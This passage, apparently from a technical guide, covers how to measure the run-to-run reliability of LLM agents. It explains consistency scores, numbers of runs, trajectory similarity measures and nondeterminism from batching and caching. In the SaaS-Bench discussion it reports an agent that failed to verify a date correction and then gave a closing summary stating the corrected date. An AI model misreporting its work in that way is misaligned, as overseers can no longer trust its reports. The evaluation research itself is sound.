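pass^k depends both on how often an agent succeeds and on how much its results vary. Rabanser and colleagues wanted to score the variation separately. For each task, they take the observed success rate p and calculate (2p − 1)², then average the results over all tasks. A task gets 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds exactly half the time. If the agent grants a refund in four runs out of five, the task gets 0.36.

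This score, (2p − 1)², equals 1 minus twice the probability that two runs of the same task have different outcomes. That probability is 2p(1 − p), and (2p − 1)² equals 1 − 4p(1 − p). A true score of 0.8 therefore means that two runs of a typical task have different outcomes 10% of the time.

The first problem with outcome consistency is that an agent that always fails gets a perfect score. Among the models that Zhou and colleagues tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 86.2% of its runs and Qwen-Turbo passed 34.4%. Yet Qwen-Turbo scores higher on consistency, 0.96 against 0.83, because it failed every run on at least 63 of the 100 problems. (Both scores are calculated from the published variances and include the correction described below.) Outcome consistency therefore means little unless it is reported with pass@1 or pass^k.

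The second problem comes from using few runs. An agent that succeeds half the time should score 0, but five runs can't split evenly, so the lowest possible score on any task is 0.04. Sometimes four or five of the results will also match by luck. On average, such an agent scores 0.33 with three runs, 0.2 with five and 0.1 with ten. Two studies could therefore report different consistency for the same agent just because one ran it more times.

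The formula that Rabanser and colleagues give doesn't adjust for this, but the adjustment is simple. If S is the average score from n runs per task, the corrected score is

(nS − 1) / (n − 1).

For the coin-flipping agent, this is (5 × 0.2 − 1)/4 = 0, as it should be. A score of 0.80 from five runs becomes 0.75, and a score of 1 stays at 1. The tester can also calculate the corrected score directly, as 1 minus twice the share of pairs of runs that disagree. If an agent approves a refund three times in five, 6 of the 10 pairs disagree, so the corrected score for that task is −0.2. Negative scores are needed to balance tasks where the runs agree by chance, and only the average over many tasks is worth reporting.

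A published figure may omit the correction, so it is worth checking. Zhou and colleagues include an equivalent adjustment in their definition of average variance, but their results seem to leave it out. With 100 problems and five runs each, the adjusted variance must be a multiple of 0.001, but their value for Gemini 3.1 Pro is 0.0336, which fits the unadjusted formula exactly. Multiplying the published value by 5/4 applies the correction, and one minus four times the result is the corrected outcome consistency.

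### How many runs are enough

Three to five runs per task will usually show whether an agent has a serious problem with repeatability, but they may not show which of two agents is better. Bjarnason and colleagues compared repeated complete passes through the 500 SWE-bench tasks without changing the setup. The best and worst of ten passes differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the model, scaffold and temperature. Devstral-2 with one scaffold scored between 60.6% and 66.6% at temperature 0. A developer who tested it once before and once after a change that had no effect could have measured an improvement of six percentage points.

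They then calculated how many passes a tester would need. In a power analysis, the tester chooses the smallest improvement worth detecting and how often the test should detect it. Here a real improvement had to show up four times out of five, with a 5% risk of a false alarm when the agents were equally good. If σ is the standard deviation between passes and δ the improvement, the number of passes for each agent is about

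15.7 × σ² / δ².

The median standard deviation was 1.5 points. At that level, detecting a 5-point improvement takes 2 passes per agent, a 2-point improvement takes 9, and a 1-point improvement takes 36, so halving the improvement roughly quadruples the number of passes needed.

Each of those passes covers 500 tasks, so nine passes take 4,500 attempts per agent. If an airline had 50 test requests that varied as much as the SWE-bench tasks do, its agent's score would vary about three times as much between passes. The airline would need about 90 passes, or roughly the same number of attempts, to detect the same 2-point improvement.

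The calculation treats the tasks as fixed, so it shows which agent is better on those 500 tasks. Predicting performance on next month's requests adds another source of error, because the test requests are only a sample of what customers might ask, and repeating them doesn't reduce that error. Suppose an agent succeeds 60% of the time and two-thirds of the variance comes from differences between requests. If the airline has room for 1,000 attempts, it could run 100 requests ten times each, which gives a standard error of 4.1 points for the overall success rate. Running 1,000 different requests once each would reduce that to 1.5 points, but the airline couldn't measure repeatability. It should probably run many requests a few times each, with extra runs for those where an inconsistent answer would do serious harm.

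A team that uses an agent for one particular job can't average over hundreds of tasks. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka studied this situation by running three coding agents with each of two models on their flight-delay task, 52 times per combination. They scored each finished program by AUC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen late flight as riskier than a randomly chosen flight that left on time. For a typical combination, the standard deviation between identical runs was 0.0107, which is larger than the 0.0095 gap between the average scores of the best and worst combinations.

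With three runs each, the weaker of two combinations scored higher 28% to 44% of the time. The researchers estimate that telling the agents apart reliably would take roughly 39 to 113 runs of each. Those numbers are high because the agents were about equally good at this task, and a team choosing between very unequal agents would need far fewer. But even a clear average advantage can be hard to see in single runs. Switching to a larger model raised the average score by 0.0091, far more than chance could explain over 156 runs, yet the smaller model still scored higher in 28% of comparisons between single runs.

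When the researchers rejected rule-breaking runs and kept the best of three, judged by score on a separate evaluation set, the median result on unseen flights was 0.0081 better than that of a single run. A team that only wants a good program can therefore stop after three runs, though it still won't know which agent is best.

Rare failures need the most runs. Suppose the airline wants evidence that its agent sends a refund to the wrong account less than 1% of the time. If the true rate were exactly 1%, the agent would get through 299 runs without a mistake with probability 0.99²⁹⁹, which is just under 5%. So about 300 runs without a failure are needed to show, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below 1%. Shorter streaks rule out much less:

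| Runs without a failure | Highest failure rate that 95% confidence can't rule out |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% |

Ten perfect runs are compatible, at 95% confidence, with an agent that fails one time in four. For longer streaks without a failure, dividing 3 by the number of runs gives the approximate upper limit on the failure rate. If the agent fails once, an airline needs 473 runs to claim with the same confidence that the failure rate is below 1%.

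The streak supports a claim only about the mix of requests the airline tested. Three perfect runs of each of 100 requests suggest a failure rate below 1% over that mix, but any one of the requests could fail more than half the time. Testing each request to the 1% standard would take about 30,000 runs in total. Such thorough testing is rarely worthwhile for the wording of an apology, but it may be for a few requests that move large sums of money. The runs also have to be independent, and the airline has to start again after any update to the model.

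### What time horizons measure

Some published results give a success rate for tasks of a given length, which can look like a measure of reliability. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time. Length means how long a human expert needs, and the agent may be much faster. The tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR runs each agent six times on each task and fits a curve to the results, in which success becomes less likely as tasks get longer.

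METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives the formula for any success rate p:

horizon at p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β),

where h is the 50% horizon and β controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. For 80% success, the horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β), which is always shorter than h. A forum user, tdko, in *tdko's shortform*, lists METR's two original figures for GPT-5, which came out in August 2025. The 50% horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes and the 80% horizon was 25 minutes. Someone who wanted GPT-5 to succeed four times in five, instead of half the time, had to choose tasks less than a fifth as long.

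The 80% figure is useful because few people would give an agent work that it fails half the time. Even 80% would be poor for refunds, but METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon. Measuring one would take many more tasks, including very short ones, and a few broken tasks could change the result a lot. Putting GPT-5's two figures into the formula gives a 99% horizon of about half a minute. This is an extrapolation, not a measurement, but it illustrates how quickly the horizon shrinks as the required success rate rises.

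None of these horizons measures repeatability, because an agent that always solves the same 80% of 25-minute tasks has the same success rate as one that solves each of them 80% of the time. METR reports that on tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always solved about a third, never solved another third and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeded half the time on the mixed third, its pass@1 would be about 50%. As k increased, pass^k would fall towards 33% and pass@k would rise towards 67%. METR publishes its raw data, so other researchers can calculate pass^k from the six runs of each task.

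Horizons have grown a lot since GPT-5 and have become harder to measure. Cotra (2026) notes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Running the same tasks more often would have narrowed that interval only a little, because the set had few tasks long enough to challenge the model. In May 2026 METR warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with that set. METR researchers Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) likewise describe the abilities that matter for AI research as improving rapidly and getting harder to measure in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*.

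A longer horizon probably makes an agent more repeatable on short tasks, but the agent's results on tasks near the new horizon can vary as much as GPT-5's did on two-hour tasks. An airline can't use either figure to estimate how repeatable its refund agent will be, because METR's tasks are mostly programming and the requests its agent handles depend on the airline's own rules, tools and customers.

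## Comparing the paths the agent took

Success counts show how often an agent's results change from run to run, but not what it did differently. If a refund agent succeeds in eight runs of a request and fails in two, the airline can look in the trajectories for something that the eight have in common and the two lack. But the successful runs will also differ from one another, often in ways that don't matter, so the airline needs to tell those harmless differences from the ones linked to failure.

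### Four measures and two refunds

Suppose the agent handles the sick customer's request twice, and both runs end with the right refund:

| Step | Run 1 | Run 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Open profile (customer 4417) | Open reservation (K7Q2) |
| 2 | Open reservation (K7Q2) | Open profile (customer 4417) |
| 3 | Cancel booking (K7Q2, reason "illness") | Cancel booking (K7Q2, reason "customer unwell") |
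| 4 | Issue refund (K7Q2, $240) | Issue refund (K7Q2, $240) |

Researchers use four main measures to compare such runs. All four can be put on a scale where 1 means no difference.

Edit distance compares the order of the tools by counting the fewest insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one sequence into the other. The similarity score is 1 minus the ratio of this distance to the length of the longer sequence. Here, replacing the first two tools is enough, so the similarity is 1 − 2/4 = 0.5.

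Divergence between action frequencies ignores order and compares how large a share of the calls goes to each tool. The usual formula is the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

JSD(p, q) = H(m) − ½H(p) − ½H(q),

where p and q are the two runs' lists of shares, m is the average of the two lists, and H is entropy in bits. The divergence is 0 when the shares are identical and 1 when the runs have no tool in common. Both refund runs give a quarter of their calls to each of four tools, so the divergence is 0 and the similarity is 1.

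Overlap of tool sets is the number of tools that both runs use, divided by the number that at least one of them uses. It ignores repetition as well as order. For the two refunds it is 4/4 = 1.

Agreement of arguments measures the same kind of overlap between the details inside each call. Abel Yagubyan's *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* compares calls at the same position in each run and scores calls to different tools as 0, so steps 1 and 2 score 0. In step 3, the runs share one of three distinct details, so it scores 1/3. Step 4 scores 1, and the average is 0.33. Matching each call with the other run's call to the same tool would raise the average to 0.83.

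So the same two harmless runs score from 0.33 to 1, depending on the measure. The table adds two runs that an airline would want to catch. In one, the agent follows run 1 exactly but refunds $420. In the other, it never opens the profile, so it doesn't confirm who the customer is.

| Compared with run 1 | Order of tools | Frequencies | Tool sets | Arguments, matched by step | Arguments, matched by tool |
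|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run 2 (harmless) | 0.50 | 1 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.83 |
| Refund of $420 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Profile never opened | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0 | 1 |

All three tool measures rate the run with the overpayment as identical to run 1. Matching arguments by tool gives a reworded note the same score as an extra $180. None of the measures accounts for which differences have consequences, so a score means little without comparing it with the results of the runs.

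### Which differences go with wrong answers

Yagubyan made that comparison with six models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama 3.3 70B. Each model attempted 19 office tasks ten times at temperature 1, for 1,140 runs in all. A typical task was to find Alice's email address and tell her that a meeting had moved. The tools were simulated and always gave the same reply to the same call, so all the variation came from the models.

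Tool order was fairly stable, with an average similarity of 0.87, while arguments averaged 0.69. Fewer than 5% of final messages matched word for word. Vague requests, such as "Help me prepare for my meetings tomorrow", lowered tool-order similarity from 0.89 to 0.79 and argument agreement from 0.72 to 0.52. Some of the gap between tools and arguments comes from the method, which matches arguments by step, so any change in tool order also lowers the argument score.

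Yagubyan then compared consistency with correctness for each combination of model and task. In combinations where tool order had a similarity of at least 0.90, 90.2% of runs were correct, compared with 61.2% in the others. Agreement between arguments had no clear link with correctness. Yagubyan concludes that variation in arguments is harmless and that consistent tool order can indicate reliability when there is no answer key.

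Part of this result follows from how runs were marked. A run counted as correct only if the agent had used certain required tools, so an agent that sometimes skipped one was both inconsistent and wrong by definition. The marking was also lenient about arguments. The email to Alice had to reach the right address and mention 3pm, but the rest of the wording was free, so most differences in arguments could not count as errors. They could in a task such as a refund, where the amount is an argument. The correlation between tool order and correctness was only 0.32, so tool order accounts for about a tenth of the variation in correctness.

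Bouchard and Chauhan (2026), in *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence*, tested several of these measures as predictors of success. Five models, including GPT-4o mini and MiniMax-M3, made one run at temperature 0 and three at temperature 0.7 on each of 478 tool-use tasks. The paper tested whether the first run was more likely to have succeeded when the other three resembled it. Overlap of tool sets was usually among the best of the consistency measures, which suggests that the choice of tools is more informative about success than their order. The other strong measure used an LLM judge to decide whether two transcripts had reached the same outcome. No method worked well for every model and set of tasks.

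Both studies compare different tasks, so task difficulty may explain some of what they found, as it may in Mehta's study. *Failure as a Process* (2026) cites an example from Mehtiyev and Assunção, who analysed 9,374 runs of coding agents. They found that longer runs failed more often overall, but less often once they controlled for task difficulty.

### A model's successes against its own failures

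Lee (2026), in *Capable but Unreliable*, avoided this problem by comparing successful and failed runs of the same model on the same task. The data came from Toolathlon, a benchmark of 108 tasks in software such as calendars, spreadsheets and online shops, which take about 20 rounds of tool calls on average. Twenty-two models, most of them from 2025, attempted every task three times. Of the 2,286 model–task pairs with three complete runs, the model succeeded every time in 12.5%, failed every time in 65.0% and had mixed results in 22.5%. Within each of the 515 mixed pairs, neither the model's ability nor the task's difficulty can explain why one run succeeded and another failed.

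Whether more capable models vary more in their results depends on which tasks are counted. Claude Opus 4.5, the most successful model, had mixed results on 47% of the tasks it solved at least once, while Gemini 2.5 Flash, the least successful, had mixed results on all of the tasks it solved at least once. But as a share of all tasks, Claude's mixed results come to 27% and Gemini's to 8%, because Gemini failed nearly everything else every time.

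Lee compared paths by listing, for each task, the tools that more than half of the successful runs had used. The list for each model left out runs by that model and its relatives, so that a model's own tool choices could not define the standard for its runs. A run's "adherence" is the overlap between the tools it used and the list.

Adherence was 0.060 higher on average in successful runs than in failed ones, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.043 to 0.077. If the list has eight tools, a run that uses six of them and one unlisted tool scores 6/9, or 0.67, and a second unlisted tool lowers the score to 0.60. The average gap is about the effect of using one more unlisted tool. It shrank only slightly, to 0.053, when Lee adjusted for run length. But the successful run had higher adherence in only 60% of the pairs, so adherence is a weak predictor of whether any single run succeeds.

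The gap was not there from the start:

| Share of the run completed | Gap in adherence |
|---|---|
| 10% | −0.002 |
| 25% | 0.011 |
| 50% | 0.012 |
| 75% | 0.015 |
| 100% | 0.039 |

The final figure is below 0.060 because this analysis leaves out very short runs and some others. The first three gaps are too small to distinguish from zero. The first call also did not predict success, since runs that opened with the less common tool succeeded about half the time.

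Lee also found that calls to unlisted tools tend to follow one another. After one such call, the next was 22.7 percentage points more likely to be unlisted too, against a baseline of 18.1%. In Lee's account, the agent makes one unlisted call by chance, the result changes what it sees, and further unlisted calls become more likely until the run fails.

An airline can compare successes and failures in the same way. Suppose its refund agent succeeds in eight runs out of ten, and it looks up the insurance terms in all eight successes but in neither failure. There are 45 ways to pick two runs from ten, so if the lookup made no difference, the two runs without it would be the two failures only one time in 45. That makes the lookup a good lead, but someone who checks 50 details, each of which separates two runs from the other eight, should expect about one such match by chance.

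### Does wandering cause the failure?

Lee argues that runs of the same pair differ only through random sampling, so unusual tool use is a cause of failure. But sampling affects everything the agent does in a run, not just its choice of tools. Suppose the refund agent mistypes the reservation number, finds nothing, and starts searching the payment records and old emails. The unusual tool use is then a symptom of a run that was already failing. Lee accepts that some unobserved feature of a run could cause both low adherence and failure.

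The late gap fits this explanation at least as well as it fits gradual drift. In one of Lee's examples, the model GLM-4.6 had to create a milestone in a software project. The list for this task had three tools, which fetched the data, wrote a file and declared the job done. The successful run took six steps. The failed run made the same first five choices, then fetched a web page at step six, made 32 more unlisted calls and never wrote the file. Writing the file and declaring the job done both come at the end, so getting stuck before then is enough to make a run miss them.

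Unusual calls may also cluster for a harmless reason, since an agent that opens an unlisted application will usually need several calls there, even if the detour is sensible. The clustering was almost as strong in successful runs (20.7 points) as in failed runs (24.7 points).

Lee estimates that restarting the third of runs with the lowest adherence, three-quarters of the way through, would raise their success rate from 44.9% to 53.7%. This 8.8-point gain comes from a statistical model, not from actual restarts, and assumes that adherence causes success and that restarted runs would adhere as closely as successful ones. Runs in the mixed pairs succeeded 49.4% of the time, so a rough check suggests that replacing the low-adherence runs with typical ones would gain 4.5 points, about half as much. An operator also doesn't know in advance which tasks have mixed results, and would waste restarts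 on the many tasks that the model always fails.

To tell a cause from a symptom, an experimenter has to return to a point in the run, change one thing and let the agent continue. Lee proposes a test of this kind, which would let one copy of a wandering run carry on and steer another back to the listed tools. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue that claims about what caused an agent's failure should normally rest on such tests, because a transcript can't show whether something caused the failure or only accompanied it. The agent may still succeed by luck when it continues from the changed step, so *ReplayRCA* (2026) compares each changed action with a placebo, in which the agent repeats its original action at the same point and then continues afresh.

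In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) directly measured how the chance of success changed during 47 failed runs of a coding agent based on Qwen3.6-27B, on tasks the agent sometimes solved. They resumed each run many times from points along its path and recorded how often the agent succeeded. In some runs, a single drop accounted for at least half of the total loss in the chance of success, while in others the chance fell gradually over several steps. Some failures therefore resemble the gradual drift Lee described, though the experiment doesn't show that unusual tools caused it. Restarting where the measured chance had fallen far enough raised expected success from 44% to 57%, but finding that point took an average of 331 continuations per run.

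### Parting early and failing late

Lee found that successful and failed runs look alike until late in the run. This seems to conflict with Yagubyan's finding that when two runs differed, the first difference came in the first two calls 60% of the time. Yagubyan therefore suggests monitoring only those two calls.

Yagubyan recorded when any two runs first differed, whether or not the difference affected the outcome, while Lee recorded when successful runs began to differ from failed ones. The two refund runs differ at step 1 and both succeed, but a third run could match run 1 until the last step and then fail by refunding the wrong amount.

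The tasks also differ greatly in length. Yagubyan's easy tasks took 1.9 calls on average and the hard ones 3.0, so the first two calls are most of the run. If the first difference were equally likely to occur at any call, it would fall in the first two calls of a three-call run two-thirds of the time, close to the 60% Yagubyan found. In a Toolathlon run of 20 calls, the first two are 10% of the run. A monitor that checks the first two calls may cover most of a short lookup, but there is little reason to expect it to work on a long task.

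Both studies could also miss an early mistake that the agent makes with the right tool, since Lee looked only at tool names and Yagubyan's marking checked few arguments. *SaaS-Bench* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes such mistakes. Its agents use a web browser to operate real business software, and a program scores each run by checking the final records.

In one task, the agent had to approve an employee's expense claim in a personnel system, enter the bill and payment in an accounting system, and log the finished job in a customer database. The experimenters restored the same starting state before every run. Three of the models made three runs each:

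| | Qwen 3.6 Plus | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| First run | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Second run | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Third run | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.10 |

Doubao was the most consistent of the three but the least useful. Even Qwen's 0.80 did not count as finishing the task, because every check must pass.

Shi and colleagues attribute such swings to early branching. Two runs diverge after an ambiguous form or a failed click, and if the agent chooses badly in one of them, it may have too few steps left to recover. This is plausible for tasks that often take more than 100 steps, but Shi and colleagues didn't resume runs from the supposed branching points to test it.

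Tool names would not help much in finding those points, because most actions are clicks, key presses and text entry, whatever the agent is doing. The important differences are in what it clicks and types. Claude Opus 4.6 also scored 0.80 on the expense claim. It dated the bill 19 March instead of 20 March, noticed the error and set out to correct it, but moved on without checking that the correction had worked. Its closing summary gave the date as 20 March.

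In another task, the same model entered a client as a person instead of a company. It then attached invoices and a payment to the wrong record, and lost 10 of the 33 available points because of that single error. A successful run would have used the same forms in much the same order. So a run can go wrong early even when its tool calls look normal, and variation in their arguments can be harmful.

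### Comparing what the actions mean

One response is to compare the meaning of actions instead of their names. Recursive Semantic Divergence, the measure that Abichandani and colleagues used as a training reward, takes this approach. It starts from a history, which is everything that has happened in a run so far, and estimates how much two independent continuations from that history would disagree:

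U(s) = E[Σ γᵗ d(aₜ, a′ₜ)].

Here s is the history, aₜ and a′ₜ are the actions of the two continuations after t turns, d is their disagreement (0, 0.5 or 1), and γ is 0.8, so each turn counts for 20% less than the one before. The idea comes from bisimulation, a method in reinforcement learning that treats two situations as equivalent if they give the same immediate reward and lead to equivalent situations. Abichandani and colleagues replace the difference in reward with disagreement between actions. Because the calculation can start at any turn, it can show where in a conversation an agent's behaviour is likely to diverge.

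If U is below 0.25, at least 1 − 2U of the probability for the next action is guaranteed to belong to a single group of equivalent actions. At a score of 0.1, for example, the agent will do essentially the same thing next at least 80% of the time. But the lowest average score that Abichandani and colleagues report, after training for consistency, is 0.317, which is too high for this guarantee to apply.

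Another model, GPT-4.1, judges whether two actions are equivalent, and it agreed with human annotation on 29 of 30 sampled pairs. The larger problem is that the method pairs actions by turn, and GPT-4.1 classed all 695 sampled pairs that used different tools as contradictory. In the researchers' example, an agent books a hotel and then a flight in one run, and the flight first in the other. The method counts two contradictions, although both runs end with the same trip.

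The same thing happens with the two refunds. If the judge accepts the reworded note, the swapped lookups add 1 + 0.8 = 1.8 to the disagreement. The $420 refund differs from run 1 only at the fourth turn, so the overpayment adds 0.8³, or about 0.5, and the harmless swap counts about three and a half times as much.

Bouchard and Chauhan's judge avoids the problem of order because it checks only whether two whole runs reached the same outcome. Its only input is the transcripts, so a confident closing summary like the one about the bill's date might mislead it. For a refund, the airline can instead look up the amount in its own database.

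### When to require a fixed path

An airline should fix the order of steps where the job requires a particular order. The agent must confirm a customer's identity before changing her booking, and the television director in CoworkerBench must get the sales manager's approval before making an offer. Rules like these usually constrain only two or three steps in the path. A test can require the identity check before the cancellation and still allow the agent to look things up in any order.

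In one of Yagubyan's tasks, the agent had to find an email, look up its sender and then schedule a meeting, and the marking scheme required that order. In another, a vague request about tomorrow's meetings, the marking scheme allowed any approach. A completely fixed path makes sense when an auditor has approved one exact procedure, but an ordinary program may then do the job better than an agent.

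For most other work, the airline can check the result and a list of forbidden actions. It needs both because the final records may be correct even if the agent opened another customer's file along the way. Rabanser and colleagues therefore searched whole trajectories on τ-bench for broken rules, such as changing a booking without authorisation. *AgentLens*, a study cited in *Failure as a Process*, found that many successful coding runs were "Lucky Passes" that succeeded through brittle trial and error. Trial and error does little damage in a test copy of a program, but with live bookings each failed attempt may cancel a booking or charge a customer.

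For the refund agent, a test could consist of these checks:

- At the end, the booking is cancelled, $240 has gone back to the original card, and no other record has changed.
- The agent opened both the profile and the reservation before it cancelled anything.
- At no point did the agent open another customer's records or promise a refund before checking the rules.

Runs 1 and 2 both pass, although their steps are in a different order. The run with the $420 refund fails the first check, and the run without the profile fails the second, even if the customer was who she said she was.

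## Finding out why the runs differ

The airline's checks can catch a run that refunds $420 instead of $240, but they don't explain why the agent got the same request right on other runs. There are five main sources of such differences:

- **Token sampling.** The software draws each token at random from the model's probabilities.
- **The serving system.** The computers that run the model can calculate slightly different probabilities for the same text.
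- **The environment.** A tool returns new data, a page loads slowly, or a customer words a reply differently.
- **Unclear instructions.** The agent reads a request one way in some runs and another way in others.
- **The choice of plan.** Several plans look reasonable, but some of them fail more often.

Unclear instructions and competing plans make an agent sensitive, so a tiny difference elsewhere can change the outcome. They don't produce randomness themselves, since an agent with no randomness, in an environment that never changed, would misread an ambiguous request the same way every time. The airline can therefore reduce either the randomness or the sensitivity, and it needs to know which matters more.

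### Freezing the agent and releasing one source at a time

The airline first needs a complete record of each run, including the exact text the model received at every call. It can then look for the first point where two runs differ. If the model received different text, the cause lies in the environment or the scaffold. If it received identical text but replied differently, the cause is sampling or the serving system. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) points out that this text includes retrieved documents, stored memories and the list of available tools. Two runs that start from the same customer message may therefore give the model different inputs.

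The first difference between two runs is only a starting point for explaining why their results differ. Bjarnason and colleagues found that coding runs often diverge within the first few percent of their tokens, and many such differences are harmless.

Next, the airline holds constant everything that could make the runs differ: the model version, the assembled text, the random seed, the tool results and the load on the server. All runs should now match. If they don't, the airline has missed a source of variation and must find it before going on. It then lets one source vary, repeats the runs, holds that source constant again and does the same with the next.

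Each effect is easier to see when it is added to a frozen agent than when it is removed from a live one. Suppose that sampling alone would make 60% of paired runs take different paths, and that changes in the environment alone would do the same. If the two act independently, 84% of pairs differ when both are present (1 − 0.4²). Switching on sampling in the frozen agent raises the figure from 0 to 60%, but switching it off in the live agent lowers the figure only from 84% to 60%, which makes sampling look less important than it is.

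The airline can keep the tools' behaviour the same across runs by replaying recorded results, but only while the agent makes the same calls as in the recording. Restoring a copy of the booking database before every run also works when the agent makes different calls. When the airline tests instructions and plans, it needs to leave the agent's usual randomness on, because otherwise the runs wouldn't show how sensitive the agent is to them.

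An airline that rents its model can hold only its own part of the system constant and measure the variation that remains. *The Price of an Explanation* (2026) kept its own random choices fixed across eight runs of the same 120 tasks, and the average number of tasks solved still ranged from 63.3 to 68.3.

### Why temperature 0 does not guarantee the same output

In *Non-Determinism of “Deterministic” LLM System Settings in Hosted Environments*, Atıl, Aykent and colleagues (2025) ran five hosted models ten times on eight tasks, using settings that should have made them deterministic. Accuracy varied by up to 15% between runs, and no model consistently gave the same outputs on every task. Combining the best answers from the ten runs, and then the worst, produced scores up to 70% apart. They speculated that the cause may be the way providers batch several users' requests together.

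Such packing matters because computers round numbers, so the order in which they add them can change the total. BF16, a 16-bit number format that many servers use to run models, can represent 1 and 1.0078 but nothing in between. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. If the computer adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.0043, which is just enough to round the total up to 1.0078. If it starts with 1, it rounds away each small number in turn and the total stays at 1.

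A server usually processes several requests together in a batch, and graphics processors (GPUs) divide long sums differently depending on the batch's size. Other customers' traffic can therefore change the order of addition and, when two tokens are almost equally likely, change which one the model picks.

In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) measured how such a change spreads. They sent 350 requests to Llama 3.1 8B one at a time, then again with changing batches. The two outputs for each request typically matched for hundreds of tokens but had little in common after the first mismatch.

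Yuan and colleagues tested 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size, always with greedy decoding. The accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek reasoning model on the AIME24 competition problems had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points in BF16, 5.74 in FP16, a more precise 16-bit format, and zero in 32-bit FP32. AIME24 has only 30 problems, so 9.15 points is fewer than three problems. On the 500 problems of MATH500, the same model's standard deviation in BF16 was 1.04 points. Reasoning models varied more than others because they write longer answers and more often have two tokens nearly tied as the most likely next token.

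Two servers can also produce different outputs even when each repeats its own exactly. In tests of a small model, *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) found that BF16 outputs always repeated exactly but often differed from FP16 outputs. An airline that tests its agent in one format and deploys it in the other may get different behaviour, and repeating the tests within either format would not reveal the problem.

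Developers can remove the effect of batching with batch-invariant calculations, which add the numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. In LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), the developers of SGLang, a program for serving models, ran several tests with 50 trials each. The ordinary mode produced up to 18 distinct outputs in a test, while the deterministic mode always produced one but was about 34% slower on average. Gond and colleagues found that when only one of 11 simultaneous requests needed a deterministic answer, SGLang's total speed fell by 56%, because the slower calculation applied to all 11. Newer systems such as *CoRun* (2026), which pads batches to a fixed size, try to reduce this slowdown.

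LMSYS recommends the deterministic mode mainly for debugging, where speed matters less than in everyday use. The mode also accepts a seed for each request at temperatures above 0, so a tester can keep the normal temperature and compare runs that share a seed with runs that don't. This is a cleaner test of sampling than setting the temperature to 0, which removes the randomness but also changes which tokens the model tends to choose.

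### A cache that changes the path

An agent sends its whole history back to the model at every step. To save time, servers usually store their calculations for text they have already processed, which is called prefix caching. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) isolates the effect of this cache by using temperature 0, a fixed seed and one request at a time. With the cache off, repeated runs of 80 multi-step tool-use tasks matched token for token in all ten combinations of model, number format and serving program. This ruled out sampling and batching, so differences that appeared with the cache on could be attributed to the cache.

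With the cache on, the Qwen2.5-7B agent took a different path than it did without the cache in 37.4% of tasks with 16-bit weights and 82.5% with four-bit weights. Storing a model's weights in fewer bits, called quantisation, saves memory and is common when people run models on their own machines.

These figures compare cached runs with uncached ones. When the experimenters repeated the cached runs of the four-bit model on llama.cpp, a popular serving program, 31 of the 80 tasks took a different path. A second cache, which stores whole conversations and is on by default, caused most of these changes. With that cache off, only one task changed. In separate tests, restoring the same cache contents before each run made every repeat match. The server was therefore deterministic, but its answer depended on earlier requests that the current user couldn't see.

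Quantisation could increase the effect either by creating more near-ties between tokens or by making the cache disturb the calculation more. From 16-bit to three-bit weights, near-ties became only about 1.2 times as common, while the disturbance grew 4.9-fold. The experimenters also converted the four-bit weights back to a 16-bit format, which barely changed their values but changed the arithmetic. The share of tasks with a changed path fell from 81.9% to 33.4%. Most of the increase therefore came from the way llama.cpp calculates with quantised weights.

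The agents solved at most 18.8% of the tasks, too few to show whether the cache affected success. On 500 school mathematics problems, the four-bit model got 453 right without the cache and 459 with it. Twelve answers changed between right and wrong, and a customer would notice such a change even though the cache had no clear effect on average accuracy.

The experimenters also checked that their controls worked. The server's command for clearing the cache returned a success message but left the contents in place. They discovered this from the server's count of reused tokens. If they had trusted the command, they would have compared two cached runs while believing one was uncached.

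### Removing randomness from a computer-use agent

In most real agents, several sources of variation act together. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues studied them on OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks such as editing a spreadsheet or changing a setting, in which a program checks the final state of the computer. GPT-5 with a scaffold called Agent S3 solved about 78% of tasks at least once in ten runs but only about 36% in all ten, so the result varied between runs on about 42% of tasks. The researchers then changed one suspected cause at a time and compared results on the same tasks before and after, usually with three runs per task.

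Their first paired test, McNemar's test, counts the tasks that became fully reliable (b) and those that stopped being so (c). "Fully reliable" means that the agent succeeded on every run. The test calculates

χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c),

and a value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. Suppose an airline rewrites its agent's instructions, and 14 requests become fully reliable while four stop being so. The result is 100/18, or 5.6, which is significant. If 30 improve and 20 get worse, the net gain is again ten requests, but the result is only 100/50, or 2. So many changes in both directions suggest that much of the gain could be luck.

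The Wilcoxon signed-rank test includes changes that McNemar's test leaves out, such as a task going from one success in three runs to two. It ranks the changes in each task's number of successes by size, then compares the ranks of the improvements with those of the declines.

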